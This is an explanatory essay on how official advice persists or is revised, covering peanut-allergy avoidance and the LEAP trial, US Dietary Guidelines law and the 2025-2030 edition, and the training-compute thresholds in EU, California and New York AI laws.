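When researchers eventually tested the official advice directly, they found that keeping peanuts away from high-risk infants made them several times more likely to develop the peanut allergy that doctors had hoped to prevent.

Peanut allergy is an immune reaction to proteins in peanuts. It usually begins in early childhood, and few children outgrow it. A severe reaction, called anaphylaxis, can block the airway or cause a fatal drop in blood pressure. In the 1990s British doctors seemed to be seeing more cases, and the Department of Health asked its toxicity committee, a panel of independent scientists, what parents should do.

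### The case for avoidance

In 1998, the Committee on Toxicity advised in *Peanut Allergy* that babies with a parent or sibling who had eczema, asthma, hay fever or another allergic disease should not eat peanuts until they were at least three. It added that these babies' mothers "may wish to avoid" peanuts during pregnancy and breastfeeding.

Allergies develop in two steps. When a susceptible person is first exposed to a protein, the immune system makes antibodies against it, which is called sensitisation. Later contact with the protein sets off an allergic reaction. Some children reacted the first time they knowingly ate a peanut, so they must have been exposed to the protein earlier without anyone noticing. The committee suspected that this exposure happened in the womb or through breast milk, because egg and milk proteins can pass into breast milk. If early contact caused sensitisation,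 it made sense to prevent that contact.

The committee admitted it had no data showing that either route sensitised babies to peanut, and called its advice precautionary. It also reported some evidence against the advice. In one randomized trial, mothers avoided milk, eggs and peanuts late in pregnancy and while breastfeeding, and kept peanuts from their children until age three. The children had less food allergy than the comparison group at age two, but not at age seven. Peanut allergy was also rare, or rarely recognised, in Africa and Asia. The committee thought this might be due to genes or to "the development of tolerance".

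In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants, recommending no dairy products until age one, no eggs until two, and no peanuts, nuts or fish until three. *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* (Leo, Dean and Chan, 2012) summarised this schedule with the note "no evidence presented". A paediatric nutrition handbook from Skyscape traces the approach partly to studies in which infants had less eczema if they drank hypoallergenic formula and started allergenic foods late. But a reduction in eczema does not establish a reduction in peanut allergy, and the infants' formula differed as well as the timing of their foods, so the results could not justify a particular age for introducing peanuts.

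Both groups of experts seem to have assumed that avoiding peanuts could do no harm, much as Hegsted had assumed about eating less fat. The assumption was easy to make because toddlers do not need peanuts.

### Follow-up without a comparison group

The toxicity committee had asked for a study of whether its advice affected the number of allergic children. The Food Standards Agency, the UK's food regulator, funded two. One, the agency's *An Investigation into Trends of Peanut Allergy* (2006), found that 47.5 percent of mothers on the Isle of Wight had avoided peanuts completely, although the committee had addressed only families with a history of allergy. According to the agency, the other study examined about 2,000 children born from March 1999, nine months after the advice, and its researchers could not detect any effect on peanut allergy, good or bad.

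There was no suitable group to compare with children born after the 1998 advice. Children born earlier were a poor comparison because sensitisation to peanut was already rising. At one centre, it had more than doubled between children born in 1989–90 and those born in 1995. The advice therefore cannot have started the trend, though it may have added to it later. If sensitisation kept rising after 1998, the advice might be causing harm, doing nothing or preventing an even steeper rise. Comparing families who followed the advice with families who ignored it would not have helped much either, because parents who already had one allergic child were probably the most careful, and their next baby was at higher risk anyway.

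An individual doctor had even less evidence. In the trial that later settled the question, about 17 percent of high-risk infants who avoided peanuts became allergic, compared with about 3 percent of those who ate them. A doctor whose high-risk patients all avoided peanuts would therefore see about 17 allergic children in every hundred but, with no peanut-eating patients for comparison, would not learn that about 14 of them could have avoided the allergy. The doctor might reasonably conclude that peanuts are very dangerous for such children and repeat the advice more firmly, even though following it had caused most of the allergies.

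In 2007 the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology examined the advice, which the government was still printing in its free booklets for new parents. John Warner, who had helped draw it up, told the committee that it rested on "indirect evidence rather than direct evidence". Gideon Lack, a children's allergy specialist in London, said it might be causing more cases of peanut allergy. The committee recommended withdrawing the advice immediately.

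### Jewish children in Britain and Israel

Lack and his colleagues compared children in Britain with children in Israel, where many parents give their babies snacks made from peanut butter. For *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence* (Du Toit, Katz and colleagues, 2008), they sent questionnaires to Jewish schools in the London and Tel Aviv areas, so that the children would have similar ancestry. Of about 8,600 children, 1.85 percent of those in Britain had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17 percent of those in Israel. The researchers also asked the mothers of 176 infants about feeding. By nine months, 69 percent of the Israeli infants were eating peanut, compared with 10 percent of the British ones. Parents in both countries introduced eggs, wheat, soya and tree nuts at similar ages.

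The eleven-fold difference in allergy fell to about six-fold once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other allergic conditions. The difference was also based on reports from parents and pupils. Doctors examined 47 of the 81 children with a reported peanut allergy and confirmed it in 36. But even on the least favourable assumptions about the children nobody examined, peanut allergy was 2.6 times as common in Britain after adjustment.

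The British children were almost six times as likely as the Israeli children to have eczema, a strong risk factor for food allergy, and statistical adjustment may not have removed all of its effect. Tree-nut allergy was also much rarer in Israel, even though infants' consumption of tree nuts did not differ between the countries. Du Toit and colleagues suggested that eating peanuts early might create tolerance to similar proteins in nuts, but something else in Israel may have protected children from both allergies. Because the feeding and allergy surveys covered different children, the researchers could not check whether the children who ate peanuts early were the ones who avoided allergy.

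Du Toit and colleagues, who had some funding from the US National Peanut Board, wanted the official advice to remain unchanged until a randomized trial had reported. The peers had concluded from much the same evidence that the advice should change without waiting for a trial. The peers' position seems more consistent, because nobody had demanded a trial before issuing the advice. The government could have told parents that the evidence was uncertain without recommending peanuts.

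### How avoidance can produce an allergy

Du Toit and colleagues proposed that the effect of peanut protein depends on how it enters the body. In their explanation, an infant's immune system usually learns to tolerate protein that the infant eats, but is more likely to make antibodies against protein that enters through the skin, especially skin damaged by eczema.

When parents stop feeding a baby peanuts, the baby's skin may still come into contact with them, because relatives who eat peanut butter can have traces on their hands when they touch the baby. This skin contact sensitises the baby, who is no longer eating the peanuts that would build tolerance.

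Several observations fit this account. Mice can become tolerant to a food protein after swallowing it once. People who wore nickel braces before having their ears pierced were less likely to become allergic to nickel. Infants with eczema had almost seven times the odds of peanut allergy if their parents had used skin creams containing peanut oil. The Food Standards Agency describes another study, in which peanut butter eaten by the rest of the household was associated with more allergy than other peanut foods were.

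The 1998 committee had noted that damaged skin might be an important route of sensitisation, but it dismissed the risk from creams because they contained refined oil with no detectable protein. It also mentioned that infants could be exposed to peanut protein by people who had handled peanuts, yet its advice on preventing the allergy covered only what mothers and infants ate. The evidence that skin contact causes peanut allergy in people is still mostly observational, whereas a trial has since confirmed the benefit of eating peanuts early.

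### Withdrawal without a replacement

The American Academy of Pediatrics dropped its schedule in 2008. It found no convincing evidence that delaying allergenic foods beyond four to six months protected infants, but, as NEJM Clinician notes, it did not recommend when to start them. In Britain, the food agency's board decided in December 2008 to recommend a change, according to Nutrition Insight's *Agency's board recommends peanut advice is revised*. The government revised its advice in August 2009 to say there was no clear evidence that eating or avoiding peanuts affected a child's chance of allergy.

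Many doctors and parents continued to follow the old advice. In 2010 Leo and colleagues surveyed paediatricians and dietitians in British Columbia, Canada. About nine in ten paediatricians no longer told pregnant or breastfeeding women to avoid peanuts. But paediatricians were still more likely than dietitians to recommend delaying peanuts and eggs for infants, two years after the Academy dropped that advice. Only 54 percent of the paediatricians replied, and they may have been better informed than those who didn't. In a British survey the same year, 45 percent of mothers with babies of eight to ten months were withholding some food, and about half of those were withholding nuts. Their most common reason was fear of allergy.

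This is not surprising, since a worried parent who hears that the evidence is unclear has little reason to start feeding a baby peanuts. When researchers tested the revised British wording, mothers asked for a simple account of the evidence and what it meant for them, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Testing of government advice on peanut consumption during early life*. Australian parents responded much more strongly when new guidelines later encouraged early peanut feeding. *Moving Complementary Feeding Forward*, a workshop report on infant feeding, describes a threefold rise in the practice there, although publicity about the trial may have contributed.

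### The LEAP trial

Lack's group had begun recruiting for the trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP), in December 2006, while the British avoidance advice was still in force. They published the results in *Randomized trial of peanut consumption in infants at risk for peanut allergy* (2015). The trial included 640 infants aged four to ten months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. The researchers randomly assigned each child either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat them regularly.

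The children in the eating group ate 6 grams of peanut protein a week, spread over at least three servings. The typical Israeli infant in the 2008 study ate far less, about 7 grams a month. The researchers analysed infants with no skin reaction to peanut at the start separately from those with a slight reaction. They tested the children for allergy at age five by feeding them peanut under supervision.

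| Infants at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanuts | Allergic at five after eating peanuts | Infants who must eat peanuts to prevent one allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skin reaction | 13.7 percent | 1.9 percent | 8.5 |
| Slight skin reaction | 35.3 percent | 10.6 percent | 4 |
| Both groups | 17.2 percent | 3.2 percent | 7.1 |

The percentages for the separate groups come from *Dietary Intervention during Weaning and Development of Food Allergy*, and the rest from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, a joint statement that allergy specialists issued after the trial. Eating peanuts early prevented about four in five cases of peanut allergy. It worked even in infants who had begun to make antibodies to peanut, whom a cautious doctor would have most wanted to keep away from peanuts.

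The researchers had excluded another 76 infants with strong skin reactions because they were probably already allergic, so the trial provides no evidence that peanuts are safe for such infants. The Benaroya Research Institute's *Protection against peanut allergy by early consumption persists following a one-year period* reports that in a follow-up study, the children stopped eating peanuts for a year, and those who had eaten them since infancy remained protected. Their tolerance apparently did not depend on constant exposure.

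### New guidelines and fewer diagnoses

In 2017 an expert panel sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recommended introducing peanut foods early, from four to six months for infants at the highest risk. The advice to wait until age three had been formally withdrawn nine years earlier, but the panel was the first US government-backed group to recommend the opposite. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) describes the panel's recommendation as a reversal of the earlier advice.

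The panel also suggested in *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* that infants without eczema or food allergy could eat peanut foods freely along with other solids, although LEAP had not included such infants. The panel reasoned that tolerance probably develops in the same way in all infants, and pointed to the low rate of peanut allergy in Israel. This argument again relied on mechanism and observation, but it was better supported than the argument for avoidance had been.

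Peanut allergy diagnoses have since fallen. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues, 2025) used health records from US paediatric practices to compare children under three before and after the new advice. Doctors diagnosed peanut allergy in 0.79 percent of children who entered the study between 2012 and 2014. This fell to 0.53 percent after the first recommendations in 2015, and to 0.45 percent around and after the 2017 guidelines. The total fall was about one child in 290.

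The new advice probably caused some of the decline, since LEAP had already shown that eating peanuts early reduces peanut allergy. But we cannot tell from the records how much, because this study also lacked a group of similar children whose doctors had not heard the advice. Subtracting the peanut figures from those for all food allergies shows that allergies to other foods fell too, from 0.67 percent of children before the change to 0.48 percent after it. Parents may have also started giving babies eggs and other foods earlier, or doctors may have become slower to diagnose any food allergy. A commentary quoted by HCPLive (2025) says the participating practices may not represent the whole country and calls for studies that confirm the allergies with food tests.

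### Why this reversal was quicker than for fat

The British advice lasted 11 years, and the American schedule lasted eight. The United States had full new guidelines within two years of the LEAP results, whereas the federal cholesterol limit remained in place for about 16 years after Hu's study of eggs.

One reason is that peanut allergy is easy to measure. It appears in early childhood, and a supervised meal can show whether a child has it. LEAP's researchers could count cases of allergy within five years, without relying on a surrogate measure. Heart disease takes decades to develop, and many other habits and treatments affect it along the way.

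The effect was also very large. A standard calculation suggests that LEAP would have needed about 7,300 infants, not 640, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14 percent reduction in allergy. The planners of the Women's Health Initiative had hoped to find a reduction of that size in heart disease. A small trial could settle the peanut question only because the advice was so badly wrong, and if avoidance had done only slightly more harm than good, doctors might still be recommending it.

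Officials also had little to change besides the advice itself. It appeared in booklets and in conversations with doctors, so changing it did not require companies to reformulate their products or schools to rewrite their menus. The main obstacle was the habits of parents and doctors, which still lasted several years longer than the official advice.

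## How US dietary advice entered law and how its five-year review worked

American advice on fat was harder to withdraw than the peanut advice because Congress had tied it to school meals and other federal food programs. Congress also required the government to review the advice at least every five years, which in principle should have kept it consistent with the evidence.

### The 1990 Act

The National Nutrition Monitoring and Related Research Act of 1990 created the five-year requirement. Before then, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had published the *Dietary Guidelines* without a standing duty to do so. The Act, now part of Title 7 (Agriculture) of the U.S. Code, requires the two departments' Secretaries to base each edition on the "preponderance" of current scientific and medical knowledge. Every federal agency must promote the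 guidelines in its food, nutrition and health programs.

This test is fairly weak because preponderance means only the greater weight of the evidence. When the studies on a question are few and poor, the departments can still satisfy the Act by following whichever side has slightly more support. They do not have to state how certain a recommendation is or defend one they carry over from the previous edition.

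The Act also makes it harder for other agencies to contradict the *Dietary Guidelines*. An agency that wants to issue dietary guidance to the public must first send the text to both Secretaries. The Secretaries have 60 days to check that it either matches the *Guidelines* or rests on new science that they accept. If one of them objects, the agency must publish its proposal and invite comments. If both still object after the comment period, the agency generally cannot issue the guidance.

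This check applies to advice but not to regulations. A number dropped from the guidelines can therefore stay in a labelling rule until the responsible agency rewrites the rule. For example, dropping the 300-milligram cholesterol limit from the guidelines in 2015 did not by itself remove the figure from food labels.

In 2014 Congress extended the guidelines to pregnant women and children under two, starting with the 2020 edition. The January 2026 edition reflects the reversal of earlier advice on peanuts. It advises parents of high-risk infants to ask a doctor about introducing peanuts as early as four to six months.

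### From committee to publication

The departments have customarily appointed an advisory committee before each edition, although the 1990 Act does not mention one. A separate law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires agencies to balance the viewpoints on such committees and to open their meetings and papers to the public.

The committee for the 2025–2030 edition had 20 outside experts, who worked for about two years. They reviewed the evidence on high-priority questions, according to USDA's *2025 Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee Systematic Reviews*. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance how to search for studies and which ones to include, so that they cannot pick the studies they like. Committees also model whole diets to check that someone who followed all of the advice at once would get enough of each nutrient.

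In December 2024 the committee sent its report to the two Secretaries. ODPHP, the HHS office that helps produce the guidelines, announced a 60-day public comment period and a public meeting in January 2025. Staff at HHS and USDA then write the guidelines, drawing on the committee's report, the comments and advice from other experts. ODPHP's *Understanding the Scientific Process that Informs the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2016) describes the same sequence for the 2015 edition.

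The committee has no vote on the final text. The departments had already differed from its advice in 2015, when they were more cautious about cholesterol than the committee had been. Such differences had been fairly modest, so it was easy to assume that the committee's report largely determined the guidelines.

### Rules that depend on the guidelines

Federal law requires school meals to be consistent with the goals of the latest *Dietary Guidelines*, and USDA converts those goals into numerical requirements, such as that saturated fat average less than 10 percent of the calories in a week's meals. The guidelines also affect food benefits for people on low incomes, a food program for mothers and young children, meals for older people, and food labels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI),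 a consumer group that campaigns on nutrition, estimates that the programs and standards the guidelines shape reach at least one in four Americans.

Food companies also adjust their recipes, because products sold to schools must fit the rules. Sometimes the guidelines in turn depend on labelling rules. For example, the 2026 edition's advice on snacks uses the sugar limits that the Food and Drug Administration sets for foods labelled "healthy".

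Tying school meals to the guidelines changed what schools serve. In *RFK Jr.'s school lunch overhaul could leave families facing higher costs*, James (2026) cites a USDA study of school lunches before and after an earlier change in the rules. Between the 2009–10 and 2014–15 school years, the lunches' average score on the Healthy Eating Index rose from 58 to 82 percent of the maximum. But the index is a surrogate for children's health. It measures how closely food matches the *Dietary Guidelines*, which the departments wrote, so the score would have risen even if the guidelines were wrong.

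The rules also lag well behind the advice. USDA proposed school-meal changes to match the 2020 edition in February 2023 and finalized them in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). By then the next committee had been working for more than a year. School cooks in 2024 were therefore adapting to conclusions that scientists had reached around 2020, partly from older studies.

### Whole milk in schools

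For more than ten years, schools in the federal lunch program could serve only fat-free and low-fat milk. The limit existed because schools had to follow the federal dietary guidelines, according to *Rep. Kevin Kiley–Backed Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act Signed Into Law* (Office of Rep. Kevin Kiley, 2026). Glenn Thompson, the Pennsylvania congressman who sponsored the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act, had tried for over a decade to bring whole milk back. The Senate passed the bill in November 2025, the House passed it in December, and President Trump signed it on 14 January 2026.

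Congress allowed whole milk without changing the 10 percent limit on saturated fat. Coutu explains in *Whole Milk Back in the National School Lunch Program* that schools may now leave milk out when they calculate the saturated fat in their lunches, so meals can count as meeting the limit even when they exceed it. A cup of whole milk has about 4.5 grams of saturated fat, which is two-thirds of the 6.7 grams that the limit allows in a 600-calorie lunch.

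The milk limit is an example of a long revision lag only if the evidence had turned against it. The committee that reported in December 2024 had just reviewed the subject and still recommended fat-free or low-fat milk from age two. It had a reason, since researchers accept that saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol, though it is hard to say how much a carton of milk affects a child's later risk of heart disease. The milk law is better evidence of how hard it is to change a rule once it depends on official advice. Supporters of the change needed an act of Congress, and both chambers voted while the guidelines still recommended low-fat milk.

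USDA relaxed the rule quickly once Congress had acted. It issued regulations in May, according to the Federal Register (2026), and they took effect on 8 June, five months after the signing. The department extended the exemption to breakfasts and did not ask for comments first. Relaxing the rule was much easier than introducing a new requirement because no school had to change its menu.

### The National Academies' review in 2017

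Congress was dissatisfied with the process and, after the 2015 edition, paid the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, to examine how the departments produced the guidelines. The first of two reports recommended ways to make the selection of the committee more transparent, reduce bias and include a wider range of views.

The second was the National Academies' *Redesigning the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), which concluded that the process had become more evidence-based over three decades but was "not currently positioned to effectively adapt" to changes such as the spread of chronic disease while also protecting its integrity. Food Processing's *Dietary Guidelines Process Is Biased* (2017) quotes this passage.

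Both sides of the diet debate claimed support from the second report. *The Process by Which the Guidelines are Created Needs Reform*, by a group campaigning against the existing advice, stressed the finding that the reviews fell short of best practice for systematic reviews. Jim O'Hara, writing for CSPI in *National Academies' review of dietary guidelines process acknowledges its strong science base*, replied that the methods were solid and mainly needed more transparency. Both readings can be true, because solid methods can still fall short of the best available. But a government that sets rules for billions of meals should probably aim for the best.

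The National Academies proposed replacing the single committee with three groups, as Agri-Pulse's *National Academy of Sciences suggests changes to dietary guidelines process* (2017) reported. One would plan ahead and choose topics across editions, another would interpret the evidence, and panels of technical experts would support them both. This could have helped speed up revision, because a committee that dissolves after two years leaves nobody to follow up on its open questions.

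The departments adopted at least part of this advice. The 2025 Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee wrote in its *Scientific Report* (2024) that it had implemented many of the Academies' recommendations, including some from a later evaluation of how the departments had produced the 2020 edition. However, the committee was assessing its own work, and the departments had still appointed one committee instead of the three groups. The Secretaries also remained free to ignore the committee, so improving it could not prevent the problem that came next.

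### The 2025–2030 edition

On 7 January 2026, Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins published the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. They called it the most significant reset of federal nutrition policy in the country's history and summarized its message as "eat real food". The document is about ten pages long, compared with more than 400 for the committee's report.

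| Subject | Advisory committee, December 2024 | *Dietary Guidelines*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat | Under 10 percent of energy, with unsaturated fat in its place | In general, no more than 10 percent |
| Dairy | Fat-free or low-fat from age two | Full-fat, with a goal of three servings of dairy a day |
| Cooking fat | Vegetable oils instead of butter | Oils such as olive oil first, with butter or beef tallow as other options |
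| Protein | More beans, peas and lentils, and less red and processed meat | 1.2 to 1.6 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, from animals (including red meat) and plants |

HHS and USDA explained their decision in a companion document, *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. It lists the committee's 56 recommendations, of which the departments adopted 14 in full and 12 in part, and rejected 30. Publishing the list was commendably open, although it gives no reasons alongside the entries. The total makes the break with the committee look larger than it was, because several of the rejected recommendations concerned minor matters such as research into what to call the food groups. The important rejections were on dairy, butter and the balance between meat and plants.

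The departments mainly objected that the committee had examined every question through a "health equity lens", which meant considering race, culture and income. They argued that scientists should first establish which diet is healthiest and officials should then work out how to make it affordable and acceptable. This is reasonable as a general principle, because a committee that mixes the two tasks may leave readers unsure whether it recommends beans because they are healthier or cheap.

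But the equity lens cannot explain the advice on fat that the departments rejected, because that advice predates it. The committee was mostly repeating the 2020 edition, which the first Trump administration had published. That edition already favoured low-fat dairy, limited saturated fat to 10 percent of calories and recommended vegetable oils over butter.

The departments also argued that earlier editions had relied too heavily on observational studies and too little on randomized trials, which is true of much of the advice on fat. They then adopted a new burden of proof, under which minimally processed food is the default and anyone who wants to recommend a highly processed food or ingredient over it needs strong causal evidence, ideally from trials.

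This rule settles some questions before anyone looks at the studies. The companion document treats extracted oils as a mark of processing, so a recommendation to replace butter with soya oil needs trial evidence, while butter needs none. The departments described modern processed diets as a "massive, uncontrolled human experiment", much as Handler had described the dietary goals 46 years earlier. Their caution about new foods is sensible, given what happened with trans fats. But although people have eaten butter for a long time, no one has run a trial showing that it is safe for the heart. Existing trials provide weak evidence for replacing saturated fat with vegetable oil.

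The departments also pointed out that obesity and diabetes had kept rising after the Senate committee's 1977 goals and the nine editions of the guidelines that followed. The increase is weak evidence against the advice, because Americans mostly did not follow it. The Congressional Research Service found no noticeable improvement in the quality of Americans' diets since 1980.

### Replies to the new edition

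Few critics rejected the whole document. Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar who has written about the guidelines for decades, praised "two excellent messages", to eat real food and to limit ultra-processed food, but thought the departments had undermined them with inconsistencies and unsupported advice on protein. She described the protein advice as doubling the old amount, which is accurate only for the top of the range, since the long-standing recommendation is 0.8 grams per kilogram. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology welcomed the emphasis on vegetables, fruit and whole grains but warned against high-fat dairy, according to Patient Care Online's *Updated Dietary Guidelines Emphasize Protein, Full-Fat Dairy, and Limits on Ultra-Processed Foods* (2026).

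Nutrition researchers at Stanford argued in Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* that many Americans could not follow the advice on food and also stay under the limit on saturated fat. The arithmetic supports them. The limit is ten percent of calories, or about 22 grams of saturated fat in a 2,000-calorie diet. Three cups of whole milk have about 13.5 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves less than 2 grams for all other food that day. Someone could stay under the limit by choosing yogurt made from skimmed milk and cooking with olive oil, but those choices follow the 2020 edition's advice.

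The Stanford researchers also listed factual errors, including the use of olive oil, butter and beef tallow as examples of fats rich in essential fatty acids. This criticism is only partly fair, because the guidelines name olive oil as the example and mention butter and tallow as "other options". Olive oil is still an odd choice, since soya oil has several times as much of these fatty acids. The Stanford page calls the rejected report "our work", so the researchers had a stake in the dispute.

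Others objected mainly to how the departments had replaced the committee. The departments had hired nine scientists through federal contracts to review the evidence again. In a February letter published by CSPI (2026), a group of doctors and researchers complained that these reviews were not systematic and that seven of the nine scientists had relationships with food or supplement companies. Four had disclosed receiving money from meat or dairy organisations, including the National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the California Dairy Research Foundation.

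The departments had addressed some of this in advance. They described the work as a mix of rapid systematic reviews, summaries of earlier reviews and broader surveys of the literature, each with two independent peer reviewers. They had also accused the old process of "institutional conflicts". It is a bad sign when scientists recommend more of their funders' products and outsiders have had less chance to challenge them, although industry funding is common in nutrition research and does not make a scientist wrong. Peter Lurie, the president of CSPI, pointed out that the earlier committee had held seven public meetings and received thousands of comments.

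The American Society for Nutrition, a professional body for nutrition researchers, approved of much of the advice but feared that abandoning the established review would undermine confidence in the guidelines. That loss of confidence may be the longer-lasting problem, because if a new administration can replace the committee's findings with those of its own experts, the next one can too, and schools and food companies will have less reason to regard either version as science.

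### Two ways for a scheduled review to fail

A fixed timetable guarantees a new edition even if nobody reconsiders the old one. The cholesterol limit stayed in the 2000, 2005 and 2010 editions, all published after Hu's study of eggs. Each committee started from the previous edition, and keeping a number attracts less criticism than dropping it.

The opposite failure is for political leaders to override the review, which is roughly what happened with full-fat dairy in 2026. Between December 2024 and January 2026, the departments moved from a report favouring low-fat dairy to guidelines favouring full-fat. No large trial of the question appeared in that time to justify the change, but a new administration had taken office and different people assessed the evidence.

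Politicians should sometimes overrule an expert committee. In Britain, the House of Lords committee was right to call for the withdrawal of the peanut advice while some leading researchers still wanted to wait. If expert committees tend to repeat themselves, outsiders with the power to intervene are one of the few remedies. The American arrangement is weak because the 1990 Act does not help anyone tell a justified intervention from an unjustified one. The Secretaries may depart from the committee without showing which of its findings were mistaken or what evidence would change their own minds.

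The 2026 edition arguably combines both failures. The departments overrode their committee on dairy and butter but kept the 1977 limit of 10 percent on saturated fat. They added that more research is needed on which fats are best for long-term health.

### The lawsuit and the next school-meal rule

On 19 August 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes plant-based diets, sued both departments. It wants a federal court to have the guidelines withdrawn, according to The Daily Intake's *HHS and USDA Face New Legal Challenge Over 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*. The group argues that the departments broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act because the nine scientists were in effect a secret advisory committee. It also relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, according to Wallace (2026), *Physicians group sues USDA,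 HHS over Dietary Guidelines*. Both arguments are largely about procedure, so the court could rule for the group without deciding whether full-fat milk is good for children.

The advice has slowly begun to enter the rules for school meals. In February the California Department of Education's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025-2030* told schools that the new edition did not immediately change how they had to run their meal programs. USDA published its proposed rule on 4 December 2026. It would require more protein, limit certain additives and sweeteners, end deep-fat frying and require all grains to be whole grains (Merod, 2026, *What would USDA’s proposed school meal standards cost?*). It would also limit added sugar to 5 percent of the calories in lunches by July 2028.

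USDA's central estimate is that the proposal would cost $7.9 billion over five years, with a range from $4.8 billion to $13 billion. Most of the money would go on food and labour, and James notes that the proposal includes no dedicated increase in federal payments to cover the cost. The School Nutrition Association warns that suppliers may also charge more because they have to reformulate their products. USDA predicts that children will eat better but does not estimate how many cases of obesity or diabetes the changes would prevent.

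Some requirements would not apply for years. Schools would have to serve protein at breakfast from October 2028 and more of it at lunch from July 2029. The next edition of the guidelines is due about eighteen months after the lunch requirement takes effect.

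## Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Several AI laws also base extra oversight on a single number, the count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Extra duties begin above 10^25 operations in the European Union and above 10^26 in California and New York. Both thresholds date from late 2023 and had not changed by December 2026, although developers had learned to get far more capability from the same amount of computation.

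### Counting training operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) and adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. Researchers can estimate the total arithmetic for most language models with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token of training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the computers work out how to adjust that parameter. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American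 ones.

A developer can also estimate a model's training computation from its hardware. If it has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. It has to reserve the chips in advance, so it knows before training begins roughly where the model will fall relative to a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a defence of these rules, adds that outsiders can verify the count and that developers find it hard to avoid. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies.

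Lawmakers had good reason to think that training computation tracked capability, because until about 2023 developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. The research group Epoch AI calls training computation a useful proxy for what a model can do.

### How the numbers became law

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. No model was publicly known to have used that many. Outside estimates for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were around 2 × 10^25. The order gave no evidence that danger begins at 10^26, and the threshold was supposed to apply only until the Commerce Secretary defined a replacement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Secretary had done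 so.

The threshold stayed in use after the order ended. The outgoing administration had already put it in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the new administration soon abandoned. California then used it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York adopted it that December in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. By then the threshold had some prominent supporters, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

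European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. The AI Act's preamble calls this an "initial threshold" and describes training computation as one approximation of a model's capabilities. At the time, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two rivals exceeded it. Both thresholds therefore reflected the size of the largest models of 2023 rather than a study of how much computation makes a model dangerous. Similarly, the 300-milligram cholesterol limit apparently reflected what Americans were eating in 1968.

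| Law | Who has extra duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Publish a transparency report with each new model above the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | Those developers, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework as well |
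| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours |

The EU duties began in August 2025, but companies had another year to comply, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why computation became a poorer guide to capability

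The thresholds are based on the assumptions that a model trained with more computation is more capable and that a more capable model can do more harm. Since 2023, several developments have weakened the link between computation and capability.

Developers have found more efficient ways to train models. Measuring this is difficult because models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same one. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level on this scale fell about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

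Developers also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. On a scale of general capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. California counts operations from this stage toward its threshold, as *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Orrick, 2025) explains. But it counts every operation equally, and an operation in reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used to train a model to predict text.

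Models such as o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Users can often get better answers by letting the model compute for longer, but none of the three laws counts that computation because it happens after training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in 2024, around when these reasoning models appeared. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that they caused it.

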